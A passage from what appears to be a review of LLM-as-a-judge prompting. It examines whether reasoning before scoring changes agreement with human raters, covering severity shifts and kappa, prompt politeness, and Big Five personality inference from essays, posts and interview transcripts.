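|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (0613) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Asking the older GPT-4 for reasons barely changed its scores when the score came first. Putting the reasons before the score added 2.08 points, even though the model gave similar reasons in both orders. With an example of the output in the prompt, the later GPT-3.5-turbo gave scores of 4.51 without reasons, 5.49 with reasons after the score, and 7.66 with reasons first. Order made little difference to the later GPT-4, however, and with the example in the prompt it scored most harshly without reasons, at 8.18 compared with 7.39 with reasons first.

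The prompt probably contributed to the effect. Chen and colleagues instructed the judge to point out issues and included special rules that prioritized the number of issues over their impact. A reason-first judge therefore gave its score right after listing faults. When they removed the rules in a closer study of one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the formats differed less. Prompting a judge to look for signs of warmth could plausibly raise warmth ratings in the same way.

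Chen and colleagues suggest that putting reasons first may help the model understand the task more fully. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, so their data can't show that the harsher scores were better. The averages also don't show whether the 25 sets kept their order, so a pure shift in severity is only one possibility.

Writing feedback first doesn't correct a judge's usual harshness or leniency either. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked five judges for detailed feedback before the score, and each judge still favoured certain scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half the responses in one collection. When the prompt included a reference answer with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference answer's. Averaging scores over several traces can't correct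 tendencies like these when all the traces share them.

### How a shift changes kappa

A severity shift can raise or lower agreement without changing how well the judge tells texts apart. The judge in the earlier example, which scored each of four messages one point too high, had a Cohen's kappa of −0.23. If reasoning lowered each of its scores by one point, kappa would rise to 1. If the human raters had been as generous as the judge, the same change would have lowered kappa from 1 to −0.23. In both cases, the Pearson correlation is 1 before and after the change.

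*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a real example from a different kind of prompt change, the politeness of the wording. Eight models rated, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage was to a search query, using up to 3,498 query-passage pairs that human assessors had already rated. Zhang and Li kept the criteria and output format the same and varied the surrounding wording across five levels, from rude to deferential, with three paraphrases of each.

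Their account uses three quantities. Δ is the judge's mean score under the neutral prompt minus the human mean, so a positive Δ means that the judge is more lenient than the assessors. D is the change in the judge's mean when the tone changes. The change in distance from the human mean is then

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

If A is negative, the judge has moved closer to the human mean and kappa should rise. For a judge that is 0.5 points too lenient, a shift of −0.3 is an improvement (A = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3), but a shift of −1.2 overshoots (A = 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2). For a judge that is already 0.5 points too strict, even a shift of −0.3 moves it further from the human mean (A = 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3).

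DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the clearest effect. Under the neutral prompt, it was 0.543 points more lenient than the human assessors, with a weighted kappa of 0.430. The rudest and the most deferential wording both made it stricter, and kappa rose by 0.054 and 0.053 respectively. The shift towards the assessors' stricter scores explains both gains; insults and flattery probably did not both improve the model's understanding of the passages. With more lenient assessors, the same shift could have lowered kappa.

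Most other judges changed little, but the general pattern held. A and kappa come from the same scores, which could by itself make them correlated, so Zhang and Li calculated A on half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half, then swapped the halves. Across the seven judges without built-in reasoning, the Spearman correlation between A and the change in kappa was −0.683. Ranking quality changed much less, by an average of at most 0.011 on NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the best passages rise to the top ten. But the scores shifted unevenly enough to reorder some passages, and Kendall's correlation between the rankings under neutral and altered wording went as low as 0.743.

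Zhang and Li did not compare reason-first with score-only prompts, but the arithmetic applies to any change of prompt. If a study reports that reasoning raised kappa or reduced mean absolute error, comparing the judge's average score with the human raters' average can help show whether the judge merely became stricter or more lenient. An unchanged rank correlation would also suggest that only the judge's strictness changed.

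Prompt wording can also affect the results. One deferential paraphrase cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, although a classifier rated it as polite as the other two paraphrases at its level. Researchers who test only one reason-first prompt and one score-only prompt could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of reasoning. Zhang and Li's design also partly confounded tone with explanation, because a rude prompt told the judge not to waste time on explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has built-in reasoning, still used 120% more reasoning tokens under rude prompts than under neutral ones, and its agreement with the assessors was lowest under the rude prompts.

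## Free-form reasoning when rating the Big Five from text

Tests on personality usually compare a model's ratings with what the writers say about themselves, a difficulty that tests on summaries don't have. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of step-by-step prompting under these conditions in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* They gave a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT a text and asked whether its writer was low or high on each of the Big Five. They used two collections of texts. Essays contains 2,467 stream-of-consciousness pieces by psychology students, and PAN contains the tweets of 294 English-language users.

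The labels in both collections come from questionnaires the writers filled in. For PAN, Ji and colleagues split the scores for each trait at the average, so two people who answered almost identically could get opposite labels.

The score-only prompt told ChatGPT to "Only return Low or High" and ended with "Level:". The reasoning prompt was the same except that it added "Let's think step by step:" at the end. Three further variants also told the model to analyse the text at the level of words, sentences or the whole document. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five traits.

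| Prompt | Essays | PAN |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Step by step | 57.8% | 60.7% |
| Step by step, word level | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Step by step, sentence level | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Step by step, document level | 58.3% | 59.3% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting effectively improves ChatGPT's ability to recognise personality, but the gain is only five correct labels on both PAN and Essays. They tested on a tenth of each collection. For PAN, that is about 30 people, or 150 labels, and the number correct rose from 86 to 91. For Essays, the percentages are consistent with a test set of 248 texts, or 1,240 labels, and the number correct rose from 712 to 717.

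Openness improved most in both collections, by 12 essays and 3 Twitter users. On Essays, losses on conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism cancelled that gain, and the net gain of five labels came from agreeableness. Ji and colleagues suggest that openness needs more inference because people seldom state it outright, whereas they often write directly about feeling anxious. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers are too small to support it.

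The word-, sentence- and document-level instructions don't add much. The document level worked best on Essays and the sentence level on PAN. Ji and colleagues say this is because students wrote each essay in one sitting, while tweets come from many different moments. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and the best level beat plain step-by-step prompting by only six labels on Essays and three on PAN. On Essays, the word- and sentence-level prompts did no better than asking for the labels alone.

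Later in the same study, Ji and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt on what appears to be the whole PAN collection to check for bias by gender and age. Its average accuracy was 55.5%, well below the 60.7% on the 30 test users. They give no score-only figure for the whole collection, so it isn't known whether any of the gain would remain.

ChatGPT also probably did not reason before it answered. The reasoning prompt still contained the instruction to return only "Low" or "High". In the sample reply that Ji and colleagues print, the model gives the label for each trait and then a short reason in brackets, such as a mention of feeling pressure to do well in school. This is closer to explaining a label afterwards than to reasoning before choosing it, although the reason for one trait could still influence the label for the next. Some replies contained no explanation.

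### The Kent State interviews

Two studies from Kent State University used longer texts, a newer model and scores from 1 to 5 instead of labels. The studies are *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) and *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). Both use the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

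The interviewers asked adults in the United States about their daily activities, a recent difficult experience, how they coped, and one negative and one positive event. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes, and the transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. In the same session, the participants filled in the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two statements for each of the Big Five. After data cleaning, 518 participants remained.

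Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. In the score-only prompt, they asked for five scores in a fixed format. In the reasoning prompt, they asked the model to summarise the emotional tone and main themes, identify statements or ways of speaking linked to each trait, and justify the scores from these observations before giving them. They left the choice of cues to the model, whereas PsyCoT takes its steps from questionnaire items. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the model's scores and the participants' own answers.

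| Trait | Score-only | Reason-first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.250 | 0.236 | −0.014 |
| Agreeableness | 0.132 | 0.133 | +0.001 |
| Neuroticism | 0.065 | −0.009 | −0.074 |
| Openness | 0.020 | 0.051 | +0.031 |
| Extraversion | 0.041 | 0.005 | −0.036 |
| Average | 0.102 | 0.083 | −0.018 |

These changes are too small to be even mild evidence that reasoning does harm. With 518 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.044 (1/√(n − 1)). Four of the five changes are smaller than that, and the average fell by less than half that amount.

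The drop on neuroticism is harder to dismiss. Both prompts rated the same people, so chance errors partly cancel when one correlation is subtracted from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(2(1 − ρ) / n)

when both correlations are small. With ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.044, and the drop is 1.7 standard errors. With ρ at 0.8, it gives 0.028, and the drop is about 2.7 standard errors, which would be borderline evidence even after allowing for the fact that there were five traits to look at. The published correlations alone can't settle which is closer. If the drop is real, one possible cause is the instruction to summarise the emotional tone. The interviewers had asked everyone about bad experiences, so the tone of a transcript may depend more on what had happened to the person than on how prone to worry they are.

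Reasoning didn't fix the level of the scores either. Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted scores into low, moderate and high and found that the models put nearly 300 too many people in the high group for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where only about 100 belonged. The reasoning prompt made the distribution slightly more balanced for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and hardly changed it for the other two models. Cohen's kappa never exceeded 0.06 for any trait in this comparison of models and prompts.

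The 2025 comparison may also have used the wrong score-only prompt. According to the text, this prompt asked for the scores directly, but the template printed for it contains the same three reasoning steps as the reasoning prompt. If the researchers ran that template, they compared two nearly identical prompts, so the results should not differ. The 2026 paper shows a proper score-only prompt, but both papers report a correlation of 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness without reasoning. They may be reporting the same run, so the doubt about the prompt may also apply to the table above.

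The third model in the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, complicates the comparison in another way. Its developers trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so it probably used built-in reasoning in the score-only condition too.

DeepSeek made that model from Llama 3.3 70B, the other large model in the study, so comparing the two gives a rough test of built-in reasoning. When they predicted answers to the ten questionnaire statements, Llama had the higher correlation on six and the DeepSeek model on four. The DeepSeek model's correlations were mostly near zero, although its absolute errors were often smaller. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's extra training changed more than whether the model reasons, but it doesn't suggest that built-in reasoning helped the model tell people apart.

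### Is personality too diffuse for step-by-step reasoning?

Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning made little difference because personality traits are "latent and globally distributed across language use". On this view, extraversion shows in thousands of small choices of word and tone, so a judge that has to name a few cues would lose most of the signal. Arithmetic is different because a model can write down the steps.

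If stepwise analysis did poorly because it misses a diffuse signal, the judge should do reasonably well when it scores the whole text without naming cues. But the score-only correlations averaged 0.10, and three of the five were below 0.07, so there was little performance for reasoning to reduce. The comparison can't show that stepwise analysis misses the signal unless the score-only prompt picks it up.

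A simpler explanation is that the interviews contain little information about how these people answered the questionnaire. One participant, a firefighter, talked about spending the morning with two sons, going to the gym, a stressful first big incident as a lieutenant and the first baby the crew delivered. The BFI-10 measures openness by asking whether someone has few artistic interests and whether they have an active imagination. A judge would still have to guess those answers from the excerpts, however long it reasoned.

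The length of the transcript is relevant to both explanations. When Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the judge only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they rose to 0.219 for agreeableness and 0.214 for conscientiousness. The full transcripts, about three times as long, did no better. If the signal were spread evenly throughout the transcript, the extra 2,000 words should have raised the correlations further. But small models can miss information in long texts, so this result doesn't rule out the first explanation.

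These interviews may contain some information about openness and neuroticism that GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings did not reflect, with or without reasoning. The best evidence for this comes from Zhu and colleagues (2026), who trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on the interviews with three different settings. Its correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.26 for openness and from 0.20 to 0.24 for neuroticism, while GPT-4.1 Mini's were close to zero with either prompt.

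These figures are unreliable, however. The same model's correlation for conscientiousness went from 0.22 to −0.10 when only the training setting changed. If the test group was the same fifth of the participants set aside for the simpler trained models, it contained about 104 people, and the standard error of each correlation is near 0.10. The participants also came from several studies of people facing different kinds of stress, so a trained model can learn which groups tend to score higher without learning to read personality from speech.

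### What self-report can and can't show

Even skilled human observers predict self-reports only moderately well. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recorded 646 people answering interview questions for a fictitious management traineeship. They wrote four of the questions to bring out one trait each. The extraversion question was about how the person usually behaves when joining a new team. At least three observers with nine hours of training rated each person from the videos.

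The observers' average ratings correlated with the participants' self-reports at 0.42 for extraversion, 0.41 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.22 for honesty-humility, which is not a Big Five trait. The self-report questionnaire had 100 items and good internal consistency, so noise in it explains only a small part of the gap between the ratings and the self-reports. GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.25 for conscientiousness looks less poor beside these figures, since the model read transcripts of interviews that weren't designed to reveal that trait.

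The interviewer's questions also matter when the interviewer is a chatbot. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) review an experiment by Peters and colleagues in which 600 people talked to GPT-4 and filled in a 60-item questionnaire. When the chatbot's task was to assess their personality, its ratings correlated with their self-reports at about 0.44 on average. The correlations were lowest when it acted as a neutral assistant. Conversations can therefore reveal a fair amount about self-reported traits, which would make them useful for comparing score-only and reason-first prompts.

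Noise in a questionnaire as short as the BFI-10 can also hide a small benefit from reasoning. If its two statements for a trait had a reliability of 0.5, a rise in the true correlation from 0.15 to 0.20 would be measured as a rise from about 0.11 to 0.14, which is less than one standard error in the Kent State sample.

Noise is only one limit of tests against self-report, because a text can also express a trait differently from how its writer would answer a questionnaire. Careful reasoning can therefore improve a judge's reading of the text and still lower its score on the test. These tests can show whether reasoning helps a judge predict questionnaire answers, but not whether it helps the judge rate the traits expressed in a text.

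Ji and colleagues treat the best existing system, with 80.9% accuracy on Essays, as the standard ChatGPT still had to reach. Di Cursi and colleagues consider that figure inflated and put typical results for earlier systems between 55% and 65%. If they are right, ChatGPT was already in that range with a score-only prompt, and here too the essays may have limited how much reasoning could add.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

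Results have been similar with more capable models so far. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds a "digital twin" of a user from conversations. As a baseline, they tested direct and reasoning prompts on Essays and on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts that also uses self-reported traits. The reasoning prompt asked the judge to consider topics, style, values, goals, interests and signs of the Big Five before answering. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

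| Model | PANDORA, direct | PANDORA, reasoning | Essays, direct | Essays, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 0.451 | 0.455 |
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.469 | 0.472 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.473 | 0.482 |

Reasoning made the error larger in all six comparisons. For the two large models, the differences are between 0.001 and 0.004, too small to matter in practice. The three models rated the same texts, so the six comparisons aren't independent. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.6-Max can reason without being asked, so unless the experimenters switched this off, both models also reasoned under the direct prompt.

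OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, lost more accuracy. Its root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, rose from 0.333 to 0.370 on PANDORA and from 0.519 to 0.551 on Essays. This could happen if the model gave more extreme scores after writing about thin evidence. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning may amplify weak evidence, but they did not test this. They report errors but not correlations, so the model may have ranked the writers as well as it did without reasoning.

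The Essays figures also show that none of these judges could tell much about the writers. The labels in that collection are 0 or 1, so answering 0.5 for everyone would give a mean absolute error of 0.500. GPT-5.4 improved on that by 0.049 without reasoning and by 0.045 with it.

Lin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt on a task where the judge had to name the emotion in each of 564 lines of everyday dialogue. Reasoning raised accuracy for all three models tested, from 62.6% to 67.6% for GPT-5.4, from 58.2% to 60.6% for Qwen-3.6-Max and from 51.6% to 61.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhu and colleagues had argued that personality depends on tone and affect more than on stepwise reasoning. The emotion results are evidence against the idea that written reasoning can't deal with tone and affect. They fit better with the view that reasoning can help when the answer is in the text. This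 isn't a direct test, because the two tasks also differ in other ways, including the length of the texts and the fact that emotions have distinct labels.

### The missing comparison with observers

Observers' ratings would be a better reference for trait expression, because an observer and a judge can work from the same material. Searches of arXiv preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares how well reason-first and score-only prompts match observers' ratings of personality in text. Psychology journals may contain one.

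Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, had three small open models rate people from written descriptions of their video interviews and compared the models' average ratings with human ratings. Giving the models five human-rated interviews from a different set as examples cut the mean squared error from 0.405 to 0.228 in one test and from 0.199 to 0.165 in another. The models gave only scores, and the study had no condition in which they wrote an analysis first.

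In the first of those tests, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, had an error of 0.646 without examples, higher than the small models' 0.405. This doesn't show that reasoning makes ratings less accurate, because the models differ in many other ways and squared error also penalises a judge for being too generous or too strict overall.

Comparisons between models can also favour reasoning. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, tested 27 models on 15-second video clips that crowd workers had rated for personality, and most of the top-ranked models were capable of reasoning. Those models may have ranked higher because they understand video better. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require running the same model with and without it.

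The AVI-Personality interviews would suit such an experiment because they include both self-reports and observers' ratings of the same people. A researcher could have one model rate the transcripts with and without reasoning first, then compare each set of scores with both references. If reasoning brought the scores closer to the observers' ratings but not to the self-reports, the choice of reference would explain much of reasoning's disappointing record so far. If reasoning moved the scores away from both, it would be more credible that naming specific cues makes the model miss a signal spread across the text. The observers watched the videos, so they could hear hesitation and see smiles that the transcripts leave out. For a strict test of text, they would need to rate the transcripts too.

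## Questionnaire items as reasoning steps

A prompt can also fix the judge's cues in advance by taking them from a personality questionnaire, which breaks a trait down into short statements such as "is talkative". Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *PsyCoT*, used these statements as a language model's reasoning steps. Their judge was a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023. For the Big Five they took the statements from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which has eight to ten per trait. For each trait, the method works like this:

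1. The prompt describes the task and a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), marks the reverse-scored statements and includes the author's text.
2. The judge receives one statement about the author and replies with a rating.
3. The statement and its rating stay in the conversation, so the judge sees all its earlier ratings when it receives the next statement.
4. After the last statement, the judge decides whether the author is high or low on the trait.

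The prompt also tells the judge not to explain its answers, so it writes almost nothing but numbers before it gives the label.

Agreeing with a reverse-scored statement counts against the trait. If aₖ is the rating of item k and K is the number of items, the overall score is

s = (1/K) × Σ sₖ, where sₖ = 6 − aₖ for reverse-scored items and sₖ = aₖ for the rest.

Yang and colleagues print the full record for agreeableness from an essay by a new university student. It begins with these four items:

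| Statement about the author | Rating | Reverse-scored | Value in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes notices other people's faults | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Selflessly helps others | 3 | no | 3 |
| Sometimes argues with others | 1 | yes | 5 |
| Forgives others easily | 4 | no | 4 |

These four item scores average (3 + 3 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 3.75, and all nine average 3.56. The judge chose the label "high" itself, and Yang and colleagues use the average only to check that label.

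The student writes about being shy, meeting people, going to a football game and sharing food with a brother. Nothing in the essay is about arguing or forgiving, but the judge strongly disagreed that the author argues and agreed a little that the author forgives easily. It must have based these ratings on a general impression of the writer, which the questionnaire was supposed to replace.

### More balanced labels

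Yang and colleagues compared PsyCoT with a direct prompt and with one that added "Let's think step by step." They used 247 texts from Essays and a sample of 200 people from Kaggle, a collection of posts from a forum about personality types. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, here multiplied by 100. F1 for a single label is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of texts that correctly got the label, FP the number that wrongly got it, and FN the number that should have got it but didn't.

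| Prompt | Essays, macro-F1 | Essays, accuracy | Kaggle, macro-F1 | Kaggle, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 54.20 | 58.70% | 54.59 | 55.63% |
| Think step by step | 53.05 | 57.58% | 61.14 | 72.50% |
| PsyCoT | 58.43 | 59.64% | 65.22 | 74.00% |

On the Essays dataset, PsyCoT raised macro-F1 by 4.23 points over the direct prompt but raised accuracy by only 0.94 points, or about 12 more correct labels out of 1,235. For extraversion, macro-F1 rose from 54.39 to 59.74 while accuracy fell from 59.92% to 59.76%.

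Accuracy and macro-F1 can diverge because macro-F1 penalises a judge that overuses one label. Suppose that 50 of 100 writers are high on a trait. A judge that calls 85 of them high, and is right about 45 of the high scorers and 10 of the low ones, has an accuracy of 55% and a macro-F1 of 49. A judge that is right about 28 high scorers and 27 low ones has the same accuracy and a macro-F1 of 55. Much of PsyCoT's gain on Essays seems to come from using the two labels more evenly, which resembles correcting a severity shift. The clearest exception is Openness, where accuracy rose from 55.87% to 60.73%.

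Yang and colleagues report statistically significant gains on four traits, based on five runs of each prompt. Because every run used the same essays, the tests show that the gains are repeatable, but not that they would hold for other writers. The table of these tests also probably contains a copying error. It lists a macro-F1 of 59.46 for the direct prompt on openness, higher than PsyCoT's 57.88, but still marks PsyCoT as significantly better. In the main results, the direct prompt's score is 49.11.

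The gain on Kaggle is larger but harder to interpret. Its labels come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into one of two types on each of four dimensions, and some types are much more common on the forum than others. Giving everyone the more common type on each dimension would be right 70.25% of the time. The direct prompt scored much lower than that, and PsyCoT scored less than four points higher. Users also discuss their types openly, often in abbreviations. Yang and colleagues doubt that GPT-3.5 could make much use of these, but gains on such posts may not carry over to ordinary writing.

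PsyCoT's lead over step-by-step prompting may also be partly due to the age of the model tested. The model often gave empty replies to the step-by-step prompt, such as offering to help and asking where to start. A current model would be unlikely to respond that way, so the lead of 5.38 points on Essays is weak evidence against free-form reasoning today.

### Why the items might help

The judge never explained its ratings, so written explanations can't account for PsyCoT's gain. The gain may come from rating the items one at a time, or just from having them in the prompt. The direct prompt names agreeableness without defining it, whereas PsyCoT's prompt includes nine statements about what an agreeable person does. Yang and colleagues did not test a prompt that listed the statements without asking for ratings.

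Asking for all the ratings in a single reply instead of separate turns lowered macro-F1 by 2.43 points and accuracy by 0.37. The paper suggests that separate turns keep the judge focused on one statement and make its ratings more consistent, because the earlier ones are in its context. But a model that writes all its ratings in one reply also has the earlier ones in its context, so focus is the likelier explanation.

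Shorter questionnaires also did worse. A 20-item one lowered macro-F1 by 1.01 points. A 10-item one, with two statements per trait, lowered it by 3.70 to 54.73, barely above the direct prompt. This is what one would expect if the judge makes a somewhat different error on each item. If each rating has error variance σ², and the errors on any two items correlate at ρ, the error variance of the average is

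σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Going from two items to eight cuts the error variance from 0.50σ² to 0.125σ² if errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only from 0.75σ² to about 0.56σ² if ρ = 0.5. Questionnaire length may not be the whole explanation. According to Yang and colleagues, the essay writers had rated themselves on the same 44-item inventory, so the longest questionnaire was also the one used to produce the correct labels.

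Correlated errors may also explain why PsyCoT did worse on neuroticism, where macro-F1 fell from 59.95 with the direct prompt to 56.58. Many of the essays contain a lot of negative emotion, which Yang and colleagues think misled the judge into giving high ratings to statements such as "The author worries a lot." If an essay's mood biases the ratings of all eight neuroticism items in the same direction, averaging them can't remove the error.

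Asking about each trait separately, a simpler kind of decomposition, made a larger difference. With direct prompts, Yang and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 46.85 when they asked about all five traits at once and 54.20 when they asked about each one separately, a gain of 7.35 points without a questionnaire or reasoning. The prompts used by Ji and colleagues and in the Kent State interview studies covered all five traits together, which may have lowered scores in both their direct and their reasoning conditions.

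### Richer descriptions without item ratings

In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (November 2025), Di Cursi and colleagues gave judges more information about each trait without having them rate it item by item. In their simple prompt, they named a trait and asked for a 1 if the text expressed it and a 0 if not. In the enriched prompt, they added a description of the trait, more specific signs of it, and adjectives associated with each answer. They ran 135 experiments on Essays, Facebook posts and Reddit posts, using four small open models and GPT-4, which received only the simple prompt.

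The clearest benefit of the enriched prompt was fewer invalid replies. On Essays, about 80% of replies from Phi-3, the smallest model, were invalid with the simple prompt and none with the enriched one.

Even when the models gave usable answers, the answers were rarely good. Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 of at least 0.5 for both "present" and "absent". Among the four models that received both prompts, 4 of 60 experiments reached this threshold with the simple prompt and 7 of 60 with the enriched one. The best result came from Mistral, which used the enriched prompt to judge agreeableness in Facebook posts with 60.8% accuracy, compared with the 53.6% it would have scored by answering "present" for everyone.

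The enriched prompt also made judges more likely to label a trait as present. They correctly identified more of the people who had the trait but fewer of those who didn't. For Mistral on agreeableness, this offset an earlier bias towards "absent" and produced the most balanced result in the study. For other combinations of model and trait, it often made the predictions more lopsided. A long list of signs may lead to more "present" labels because almost any text of some length will match at least one sign.

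Reverse-scored items offer some protection against this bias. In PsyCoT, agreeableness has five ordinary and four reverse-scored items, so if a judge rates every statement one point too high, the errors nearly cancel and the average rises by only (5 − 4)/9, or 0.11 points. The protection is weaker for openness, where only two of the ten items are reverse-scored and the same error adds 0.6 points. Reverse scoring also doesn't help with a gloomy essay, which can make a judge both agree that the author worries and disagree that the author is relaxed.

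### Item ratings with later models

Zhu and colleagues point out in their 2026 comparison of methods on the Kent State interviews that researchers have shown PsyCoT's gains mainly for high-or-low labels, not for continuous scores. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested continuous scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini read 102 interviews and either scored the five traits directly or rated the ten BFI-10 items in one reply. The researchers then calculated trait scores from the item ratings.

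The paper concludes that the items improved accuracy, based on the difference between the model's average score and the participants' average. Using the items brought the averages closer in 7 of 10 comparisons and moved them further apart in 3. For GPT-4o on agreeableness, the gap shrank from 0.147 points to 0.054. This gap measures only the model's severity, meaning how high or low it rates people on average, and not whether it can tell them apart.

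The correlations for individual items give little sign that the models could rate the items accurately. They ranged from −0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.22 to 0.17 for GPT-4o mini, with a standard error of about 0.10. In Zhu and colleagues' later study of 518 interviews, the highest item correlation was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and all three models had negative correlations for "is outgoing, sociable".

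In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models answer a 60-item questionnaire as if they were the author of a set of Facebook posts. They then compared the models' trait scores with those of the 125 real authors. The models answered either all the items at once or each in a separate prompt, so that no answer could influence another. As a control, the models also answered without seeing any posts. The study dates from November 2026, but its models, GPT-4 and three small open ones, are much older.

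When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, giving it the users' posts reduced its mean absolute error for openness from 0.58 to 0.50 points on the five-point scale. Two of the small models had an error of 0.47 without the posts. Most of these users were high in openness, with a median of 4.25, so a model that answers like an open-minded person will be close to most of their scores. GPT-4's error with the posts was about 0.2 for the quarter of users highest in openness and 1.1 for the lowest quarter.

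Posts helped most when the models answered all the items together. Llama's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, but scores drawn at random from a population distribution had an error of 0.75, so the text mostly corrected a very poor default. Di Cursi and colleagues did not compare the questionnaire with a direct request for trait scores, so their results don't show whether the items helped. Good default answers are less likely to explain PsyCoT's results on Essays, because the labels are nearly balanced. Always choosing the more common label for each trait would be right 53.1% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the direct prompt and 59.6% for PsyCoT.

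Results are also mixed for models trained on labelled texts. *BIG5-TPoT* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict 60 item scores, which the researchers then combined, was more accurate than models trained to predict traits or facets (narrower aspects of traits). However, its mean absolute error was about the same as the facet model's.

### Rating facets and cues

*Prompting-in-a-Series* (Tan, Kwan and colleagues, 2025), which used facets instead of questionnaire items, reported a much larger gain. The model listed which of 77 facets, such as empathy, worry and orderliness, a text displayed, and separately summarised the author's personality with evidence from the text. It then labelled the five traits from the summary and the facet list, without the original text. With the ordinary reasoning prompt, the model worked directly from the text, giving evidence for each trait and then the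 label.

On 494 essays, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on high scorers and on low scorers) rose from 0.55 with the ordinary prompt to 0.68 with the staged method across the five traits, and from 0.51 to 0.67 for openness. Judging from its scores, GPT-4o appears to have called nearly everyone high in openness under the ordinary prompt, so the staged method made the labels more balanced here too. Both methods included written evidence, which suggests that the separate steps made the difference, but the staged method added the facets and the summary together, so either could be responsible.

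The gain is large enough to need replication. Training GPT-4o on labelled essays produced a balanced accuracy of only 0.55, no better than the ordinary prompt. The researchers also designed the summary prompt for inputs that already included the correct trait labels. Tan and colleagues state that they removed the labels for the test essays, since any left in would have inflated the results.

*From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested a different form of decomposition on spoken answers from 374 people at workplace training sessions in China. Participants looked at a picture of several characters and said which was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. About 82% of the answers about work described the speaker directly, compared with 0.3% of those about the least-liked character. Scoring all the answers together could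 count a harsh remark about that character as evidence of the speaker's low agreeableness. The cue-based method records where each piece of evidence came from and how far it concerns the speaker, so it can give such remarks less weight.

The cue-based method's scores had an average absolute correlation of 0.264 with self-reports and an average R² of 0.073, so they explained about 7% of the variation between people. Direct scoring by a language model ranked people partly correctly, especially on extraversion, but its average R² was negative, meaning its squared errors were larger than if it had given everyone the average score. The cue-based method had an advantage in this comparison because only it included a stage trained on participants' questionnaire scores. Such training can correct ratings that are too harsh or too lenient and give more weight to reliable cues, so Yang and Li do not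 attribute the better results to the cues alone.

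## Reasoning when judging tone, style and writing

Readers can rate how gripping they find a story or how warm they find an email, so studies of tone and writing quality don't depend on authors' questionnaire answers. This should make it easier to measure whether reasoning helps, but two recent creative-writing benchmarks seem to give contradictory results.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can pick which of two stories got more upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer prompts with short stories and vote for the ones they like. Since raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs where the more popular story was posted later, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. The more popular story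 was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it was longer only half the time. This left 2,480 test pairs, all posted since January 2023, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

Fein and colleagues trained three kinds of judge on the older pairs. A Bradley-Terry judge gives each story a number, r, without seeing the other story. The difference between the two numbers sets the probability that the first story wins:

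P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

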